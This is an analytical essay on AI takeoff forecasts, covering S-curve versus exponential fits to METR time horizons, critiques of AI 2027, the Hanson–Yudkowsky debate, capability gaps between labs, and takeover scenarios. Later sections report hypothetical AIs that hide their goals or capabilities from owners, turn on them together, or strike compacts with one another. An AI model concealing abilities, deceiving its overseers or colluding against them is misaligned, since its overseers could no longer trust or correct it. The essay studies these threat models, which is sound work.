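In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argued that natural growth follows S-curves and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for an exponential. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had predicted that accelerating technology would transform human life by about 2045. His evidence included a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. Some of the data came from Modis, who in 2002 had fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to milestones of this kind. Modis preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked.

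Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he thought that when one levels off, another takes over. Calculating machines went from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, and calculation kept getting cheaper. Modis thought that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with a ceiling of its own. He is probably right, but that doesn't show how high the ceiling is. His 2002 curve also implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, and a list of milestones is weak evidence for that.

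Rodney Brooks called the error "exponentialism" in his 2017 list of mistakes about AI. He pointed out that exponential growth can end because demand runs out, as well as at a physical limit, and used the iPod as an example. The memory in a $400 iPod had been doubling roughly every year and reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The doubling stopped because an iPod could already hold any reasonable person's music collection, and few buyers would pay for more. Lack of demand seems unlikely to stop AI soon, since companies would pay a great deal for a system that could do a month's work instead of a week's.

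### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The usual equation for an S-curve is the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations with a limited food supply:

growth per month = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

- *N* is the current size of whatever is growing.
- *K* is the ceiling.
- *r* is the growth rate when *N* is very small.

While *N* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As *N* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Starting from a size of *N*₀, the size after *t* months is

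*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × e^(−*rt*))

Suppose something starts at 1 and initially doubles every four months, so *r* is about 0.173. The table compares unlimited growth with two S-curves, one with a ceiling a hundred times higher than the other.

| Months | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 100 | S-curve with ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
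| 24 | 64 | 39 | 64 |
| 36 | 512 | 84 | 487 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 98 | 2,906 |

After a year, even the curve with the low ceiling is less than 7% below the exponential. No measurement of AI is precise enough to detect a difference that small, so forecasters cannot infer the ceiling from early data. Each curve inflects when it reaches half its ceiling, which takes about 26 months for the lower curve and 53 for the higher one. A forecaster who gets the ceiling wrong by a factor of a hundred therefore gets the date of the inflection wrong by a little over two years.

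METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data. When only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means that steady exponential growth so far doesn't rule out a low ceiling.

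### The plateau that Wharton researchers predicted

The argument centres on a chart of the growth in METR's "time horizon", an estimate of the length of software task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by timing skilled people on the tasks, so an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI itself takes. When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

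In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania challenged this reading of the data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 models, each among the best available when it came out, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fitted curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

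Their explanation was a model in which a system's time horizon is the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. One is the ability of the basic language model, and the other is the reasoning ability that companies began to train for in 2024. The basic ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, but the new reasoning ability was growing so quickly that overall progress still looked exponential. The model projected that reasoning would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

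Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative, not a refutation. They warned that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, that their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that nobody had confirmed that the two abilities multiply. Their simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged the comparison was unfair. They calculated the errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 10% error on a two-minute one. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling the same weight.

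The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was under five hours. The Wharton data left out METR's December result of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but all of it is above the implied ceiling.

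The two-part model did better for a while, because it predicted little slowing before the summer. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's chart with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the predicted plateau had not arrived. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

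METR's original trend was also too low. Cotra calculated that it implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she guessed 24 hours in case progress had sped up. The table shows how the pace has changed. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year at that pace |
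|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These figures come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But the doubling time on a single S-curve can only get longer, and here it has roughly halved.

Progress could still follow a series of S-curves. Ge and colleagues proved that if several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, growth stays roughly exponential until the last one levels off. This is Kurzweil's answer to Modis, with the condition that new breakthroughs keep arriving. Reasoning was one such breakthrough, but nobody can guarantee another of the same size.

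A critic can make a better case for a slowdown by identifying what will run out than by fitting a curve, because this gives a reason for the date. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but afterwards only as fast as the whole budget grows. In November the time horizon was still growing tenfold a year, the pace the post had described, so there was no sign of a slowdown yet, though it could still come in 2027.

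### Alexander's reply

In May 2026, Scott Alexander answered the Wharton forecast in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that all exponential growth ends eventually, but said it need not end at the moment somebody analyses it. He gave two other examples of people expecting a trend to flatten too early. The United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Official energy forecasts kept showing growth in solar power levelling off, but each year it grew at the same rate as before.

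These cases show that experts can make the opposite mistake to exponentialism. They don't show which mistake is more common, because Alexander chose them as famous failures. Brooks could make an equally good list of trends that people extended too far. Alexander included one himself, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Engineers could have built faster planes, but nobody wanted to pay for them.

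His more general argument is about what to expect when we do not understand the cause of a trend. He recommended Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a trend is *T* years old, the rule gives this chance that it will last at least *x* more years:

*T* / (*T* + *x*)

Alexander dated the trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. Under this formula, the chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%. He wrote that we might expect it to continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because a few trends would last for an extremely long time.

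The answer depends heavily on which trend you pick.

| Trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in deep learning since 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Growth in the size of language models since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Progress in reasoning models since September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |

A critic who thinks that recent progress depends on reasoning models can use Alexander's rule to conclude that this progress will more likely than not end by May 2028. The rule also assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, but people started to argue about it when it became spectacular, which may happen late in a trend's life. The trend has continued since May, but that barely tests the rule, which gave it a 93% chance of lasting another six months.

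Alexander intended the rule only for people who refuse to model the causes of AI progress, and he asked critics who do have a model to explain where existing models go wrong. That request is fair, but at the present pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow a hundredfold in two more years, from a working week to about two working years. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would grow elevenfold, to about eleven weeks.

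### What the time horizon measures

Both sides have so far assumed that the chart is sound. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs to examine whether the length of a task is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR's usual method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data.

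How long a task takes humans was a good predictor of its difficulty for AIs overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder than shorter ones. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

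This matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their apparent progress was easier than it looked. Later models made their gains on the steeper part of the scale, so the finding gives no reason to think that recent progress is an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend, but they warned that difficulty could rise faster or slower on tasks longer than those METR had tested, which went up to about 30 hours. Tasks that take a working week fall outside that range.

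The human times are also uncertain. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is about four months of progress at the current pace, but it would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have hired more skilled people to attempt the harder tasks, and this untested bias could change the slope.

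Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not be a measure of intelligence. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that we therefore cannot call progress exponential or say that it has hit a wall. The logarithm of the time horizon rises in a roughly straight line, and the choice between plotting the horizon or its logarithm is a matter of convenience. The METR chart can still show a change of pace relative to its own past.

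### Tasks that need judgment

METR's original tasks all have answers that a computer can check. Companies can easily train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, because the computer can reward each success automatically. This may have made progress look more general than it is. Epoch AI made the same point about the acceleration it found in April 2026, which was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

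The November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, AIs designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, AIs rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are a problem for forecasters who treat the time horizon as a general measure. To take over AI research, an AI has to choose which questions to study and recognise a promising result, and it may not learn for months whether it chose well. But models are also improving at this kind of work. On the task of designing tests, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. Ratings like these can't be used to calculate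 a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more damaging comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), checking the forecasts against figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. He uses time horizons at an 80% success rate, which are much shorter than those at 50%. To get forecasts for recent models, he converts their scores on Epoch AI's combined index into time horizons. These are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents manage inside the company, and 41 times as long as those that Google's manage. The original forecast in *AI 2027* is more than 110 times as long as either company's tasks.

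The conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

Those numbers may be compatible with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), even though the two seem to conflict. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that can do some three-day tasks under human direction may still fail at one ten-minute task in five. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. At a 50% success rate, their horizon would therefore be a couple of hours rather than 12 minutes. Success falls slowly as tasks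 get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the chosen threshold.

Naam discusses three objections to his comparison. Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for the conversion, Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies that published data, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could badly distort an 80% threshold, because if one task in seven is impossible, an AI has to succeed at 93% of the others to reach it.

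METR had already warned that horizons could differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. A gap of 33 or 41 times is within that range, though many readers of the chart will have expected a much smaller one. METR times people who are new to a project, such as freelance contractors, and an employee who knows the code needs less time for the same task.

The gap's importance for a takeover depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so the horizon on real work would trail the horizon on tests by 18 months at the current pace, or three years at the old one. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, and forecasts based on the chart will be badly wrong. More data of this kind could settle the question, but four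 months from one company is too little.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with a quantitative forecast of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of their best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, the computational physicist who had written about the falling apple, published a long critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

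The main target was a curve that rises faster than an exponential. The forecasters had given substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, the next 3.24, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On such a curve the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, wherever it starts. The starting point makes little difference even to nearer targets. Suppose a superhuman coder is ten doublings away, which takes 26 months. If today's AI had a horizon a thousand times shorter, the target would be twenty doublings away and would take 35 months. The delay is only nine months, compared with 40 on an ordinary exponential.

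titotal argued that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve and that it fitted the historical data poorly. He also objected that the model's complexity made it look more rigorous than it was, and that people should not base important decisions on it.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied for the forecasters. They accepted some criticisms and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. They argued that going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may require several new skills, whereas an AI that can manage a one-year project may need hardly any more to manage a two-year one. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them would have no fixed horizon. They also pointed out that people who plan for slow progress are relying on a forecast too.

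The argument about skills is reasonable for very long tasks, but it doesn't support the figure of 10%, or applying it from the beginning, when horizons were still measured in minutes. At the end of 2025 the forecasters replaced the model with one that predicted full automation of coding several years later than the original had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The speed-up at Anthropic has since been ahead of the original scenario, but task lengths inside OpenAI and Google are far behind it. titotal's criticism of the method is valid whether or not the forecast proves accurate, since a poorly justified model can still give a roughly correct date.

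### A ceiling does not have to be low or distant

Proponents of the fast takeover scenario can agree with Modis and Brooks that growth in AI will stop. To refute the scenario, a critic has to show that growth will stop before an AI is capable enough to take over. An S-curve helps show this only if its ceiling comes from something we can measure, such as the supply of chips, electricity or money.

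Nobody knows what level of ability would be dangerous, either. A takeover would involve long plans in which a single failure might alert people, so a 50% chance of completing a two-year software project is probably not enough. On the other hand, while a system that only imitated human writing might level off near human ability, reinforcement learning can reward a proof or program that no person would have thought of.

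The argument for an intelligence explosion also depends on feedback that changes the rate of progress, not on extending a trend. Good described it in 1965, when there was no trend in AI to extend. A steady exponential on METR's chart is not evidence of such feedback, since companies have rapidly increased their spending on chips and researchers over the same period. METR's assessment of Anthropic is more relevant, because METR looked there for an effect of AI on the pace of progress.

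For the same reason, a ceiling does not rule out an explosion. The logistic equation already contains feedback, since growth is proportional to *N*. In the strongest case from the economists' growth equation, where φ + λ is 2, growth is proportional to *N*² instead. Adding the same brake gives

growth per month = *r* × *N*² × (1 − *N*/*K*)

This also produces an S-curve. With a start of 1, a ceiling of 100 and a first doubling in about four months, it climbs from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about one month. The ordinary S-curve with the same start and ceiling takes 25 months. The shape of past growth cannot show whether feedback that strong is possible. If it is, AI could level off as Modis would expect and still leave people almost no time to react on the way up.

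## Could one AI get far ahead of all the others?

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, agrees that growth could become very fast. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson (2023) wrote in *AI risk, again* that if past trends continue, it will go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, and then double every few months or faster, most likely because of AI. He rejects the idea that a single AI would have this growth to itself, so his objection is to the second step of the scenario, in which one system outruns all the others. It would still apply if proponents were right about speed.

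### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began his side of the debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky) by imagining a company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, and to keep the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a head start on such a general technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because effective tools require "thousands of small insights", which usually build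 up across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that even seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much.

Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Several of them apply to AI:

- If rivals can learn about one another's work, they copy the best of it and the gap shrinks.
- Shared standards make copying easier.
- Firms that buy from one another share in one another's gains.
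- If quality depends on a few crucial choices, and not on many small ones, competitors differ more.
- If winning once makes it easier to win again, the gap grows.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also pointed out that an AI that took over poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. The two men disagreed mainly about which factors would be strongest.

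Recursivity does weaken the Engelbart example. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, whereas an AI that can do research adds to the number of researchers. But the example still shows that a team can understand where a technology is going years before everyone else and gain very little power from it.

Hanson's historical evidence is that farming and industry raised large parts of the world together. According to *Tracing the steps*, a forum essay about a second debate between the two in 2011, he gave the example of Edinburgh, which benefited from industrialising early but did not take over the world. Britain as a whole, however, came to rule about a quarter of the world's land, although this took generations and left strong rivals in place. Hanson acknowledged an older exception, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. He thought later innovations had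 spread more evenly, mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

### The comic-book plot

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of emulated human brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage, which describes a small team that finds a powerful innovation in its AI's architecture, which then helps the team find more. Within days or months, this AI is better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, stealing resources, or both. Hanson wrote that this "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", with a lone genius working in a hidden lair.

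The joke makes a serious point, because the story requires several unlikely things at once. An enormously valuable innovation must still be undiscovered, and one team must find it first and keep it secret while it grows. Hanson gave fifteen reasons to doubt this. He argued, for example, that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that brains, like cities and economies, depend on many useful details, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

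In the comments, Luke Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the research Hanson cites often supports much weaker claims than he makes. The claim about geniuses is open to dispute, since Amodei credits much of the progress in biology to a few researchers.

Yudkowsky's view is close to Amodei's on this point. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expects the first transformative AI to depend on a new discovery and not just on a bigger version of an existing model. Similarly, the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first plane that could fly, rather than a plane with four times the wingspan of the last failure. Yudkowsky also points to evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics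 and spaceships.

Hanson thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Once a species can share enough of it, knowledge accumulates, so a small difference in brains could have had a very large effect. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that a small change can matter enormously. But an AI company can copy a rival's idea, which chimpanzees could not do with the human brain.

Reasoning models give some evidence on how long it takes competitors to copy an idea. The idea behind these models was unusually valuable, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, which anyone could download, the following January. OpenAI's lead of about four months would be plenty in a scenario that lasts weeks but not in one that lasts years.

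### Why would nobody notice?

Yudkowsky answers the problem of copying by arguing that a self-improving AI would keep its improvements inside its own system. But the company that owned it could still see what was happening, and Hanson thought ordinary testing would reveal any problems in time.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 post by someone who shares Yudkowsky's view, answers Hanson's objections. Hanson wrote that the AI would have to stop others from using its key innovation, and the post replies that a superintelligence could create its own economy from scratch. He also wrote that the AI would have to solve the coordination problems that hamper large organisations, and the post replies that its abilities would dwarf them. Finally, he found no precedent for "one tiny part" of the world suddenly exterminating the rest, and the post replies that an intelligence explosion would be a unique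 event.

Hanson replied in the comments that an AI becomes superintelligent only after it has gotten far ahead of the others, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. He is right, and the post's answers about the economy and coordination have the same problem, because they describe what an AI could do after it had won.

Another commenter suggested explanations that don't require superintelligence. The commenter said companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt a training run when a model reached a threshold. Even if a company did halt a run, managers might resume it because the model seemed fine, or impatient employees might take the idea to a less careful competitor. Hanson answered that businesses watch their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began to leave. The commenter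 replied that an AI planning a takeover would not drive customers away before it was ready.

Part of this is out of date. Companies now test for dangerous abilities, and outsiders have measured the acceleration at Anthropic. People are noticing the growth and continuing anyway, as they do in *AI 2027*. That answers Hanson's question about control, but it no longer supports the idea of one AI far ahead of the others, since the company's leaders in *AI 2027* take the risk because they are not far ahead.

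*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also doubts that economic history can tell us much. It argues that to estimate whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would work out what the bomb does rather than look at growth rates. This is a good reason not to treat three past transitions as a law, but physicists can calculate a bomb's effects, and nobody has a comparable model of a runaway AI. Hanson complained that his critic appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating rates of change.

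### Christiano's gradual takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes a position between the two. Like Hanson, he expects change to be continuous and to involve many actors, but far quicker than past economic transitions. He predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period, averaging about 19% growth a year, before it first doubles in a single year. It currently takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten.

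Christiano argues that if someone can build an impressive machine, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one earlier. He applies this to the feedback loop as well, and expects AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement" to arrive before AI that excels at it. People would then have warning, and no single group would control the outcome. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

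Yudkowsky replied that even smooth progress might not be visible in the economy. Governments could take years to approve self-driving cars, while a dangerous AI would need no approval. An AI might also hide what it can do. Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon, so its best plan is to behave unremarkably for a year. Yudkowsky also doubted that the underlying progress would be smooth, comparing it to nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have.

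Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans suggests that AI will make a similar jump. Christiano thought evolution could produce a sudden jump because it had not been selecting for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities were still available. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years before it thinks to hire a sales department. Christiano argued that AI companies should find such improvements as they go, because they are always trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky granted some of this but still thought that self-improvement would produce a fast takeoff. Alexander, who had summarised both sides, ended up thinking that the chimpanzee example should not count for much.

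So far, events have fit Christiano's view better, because the measured acceleration at Anthropic looks like mediocre self-improvement. His prediction about world output remains untested. But a gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee that competitors will stay close. If progress becomes fast enough, a company a few months ahead could be far more capable than its rivals, so it matters how large today's gaps are and whether they are growing.

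### The gaps in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an "Intelligence Index". Anthropic's best public model scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). In mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Google's highest score had been 50.

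The leader also depends on the test, and no company has the all-round lead that the scenario describes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October, models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work but reports that it was poor at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* describes a similar split in the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall by 166 to 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

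Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight release and the earlier date when a public proprietary model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Year of release | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 |
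| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Both lags are short enough to cast doubt on the idea that one company will have the technology to itself.

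These figures probably understate the lag. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests or tests with hidden answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. A takeover would presumably begin with a company's private model, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with such models.

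A month's lead also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. The time horizon on METR's software tasks was doubling every seven months in early 2025, so DeepSeek-R1's lag of 130 days meant that the leader's horizon was about 1.5 times as long. At the latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a lag of 93 days means that it is about 1.8 times as long. A lead of that size is commercially useful but far too small to defeat the rest of the world.

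### Does AI research widen the lead?

If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind, with the same number of chips and without copying anything. The economists' growth equation then gives the ratio between the leader's algorithms and the rival's at each stage. As before, the leader's first doubling takes a year, and φ + λ determines whether later doublings get slower or faster.

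| Leader's improvement so far | Progress slows (φ + λ = 0.5) | Steady growth (φ + λ = 1) | Progress accelerates (φ + λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 8-fold | 1.08 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 32-fold | 1.04 | 1.19 | 5 |

In the first column the rival gradually catches up, and in the second the ratio never changes. In the third the ratio grows without limit, but mostly at the very end. The leader's algorithms become five times as good as the rival's only about three weeks before the equation reaches infinity and stops making sense. Even when the leader's algorithms are five times as good, a rival with five times as many chips could run as many AI researchers.

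The small gaps in the 2026 figures count against the idea that someone is already pulling away. They don't rule out someone doing so later, because under strong feedback the gaps would stay small until shortly before they became enormous. Proponents still have to show that the feedback is that strong.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. If that difference lasted, Anthropic would gain a year's worth of ordinary progress on Google every year. But Google's jump of ten points in three weeks suggests that Anthropic is not gaining so steadily, at least among released models.

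A leader could also make itself harder to copy. Some followers may rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In October 2026 a column on the Chinese site DoNews, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, described the American companies' accusations of distillation and their new defences against it, and presented Kimi K3.1 Pro as a reply to people who thought Chinese progress had depended on copying. The strongest defence would be not to release the model, since rivals can't train on outputs they never see, but the company would then lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the leading companies may also benefit from being able to train directly on feedback from their users. In Hanson's terms, defences against distillation make copying harder, and training on user feedback makes winning cumulative.

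### Takeover by many AIs

Proponents can also reply that a takeover does not need one dominant AI. In the comments on Hanson's 2023 post at Overcoming Bias, a reader outlines how it might happen without an intelligence explosion:

1. Companies and governments hand over more and more power to AIs that seem to work well. The AIs have goals that nobody intended, and they hide them.
2. People may then discover the deception. The AIs no longer gain anything by pretending, so they all turn against their owners at once.
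3. If people never discover it, the AIs that stop spending resources on humans outcompete the ones that continue.

Humans lose control in either case, even though no AI ever has a large lead. The commenter assumes that AIs will reliably acquire bad goals, which is a claim about their motives rather than their power. If the claim is true, a close race between AIs gives humans little protection.

The commenter expects the AIs to act together if they are copies of one model. A company may run thousands of copies at a time, and because they have the same training, they probably have the same goals. This argument holds if the goal is about the world, such as making as much of something as possible. It is weaker if each copy's goal is power or safety for itself, because the copies would then be competitors. Copies may also receive conflicting instructions from different customers.

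The same commenter thinks different models would be no better aligned with one another than with us, and expects a war of all against all that humans might not survive. Another argument in the same discussion is that a stronger AI would always prefer to fight, because destroying a rival would bring temporary losses but a permanent benefit.

That leaves out the possibility of a deal. Suppose one AI had an 80% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything worth having. If they fight, the stronger AI can expect 72% of the original total and its weaker rival 18%. Any agreement that gave the stronger AI between 72% and 82% would be better for both than fighting. They would fight only if they disagreed about their chances or could not trust each other to keep the agreement.

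Yudkowsky anticipated this in 2008 when he added "compacts", binding agreements to share the proceeds, to the list of factors that keep competitors equal. AIs might be better than people at making compacts, for instance if they could inspect each other's code or jointly build a successor that served both. In *AI 2027* the American and Chinese AIs make such a deal. But nobody has shown that systems as opaque as today's could verify each other's intentions. Humans could offer deals too, and an AI that expected little from its partners might do better by exposing them.

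Hanson relies on this sort of rivalry. He regards large organisations as superintelligences of a kind, which we keep tolerable through competition. He expects some AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks people as a whole will be fine if each venture is only a small part of the world.

Rivals can check one another only if they don't all fail together. Suppose there are five leading AIs, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a takeover. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are willing is 1 in 100,000. If each AI's willingness depends on the same flaw in a training method that every company uses, the chance is 10%. Copying keeps competitors close together, which Hanson sees as a safeguard, but it also makes a shared flaw more likely. That is a serious problem for his argument, though a shared flaw would not by itself give the AIs a shared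 plan.

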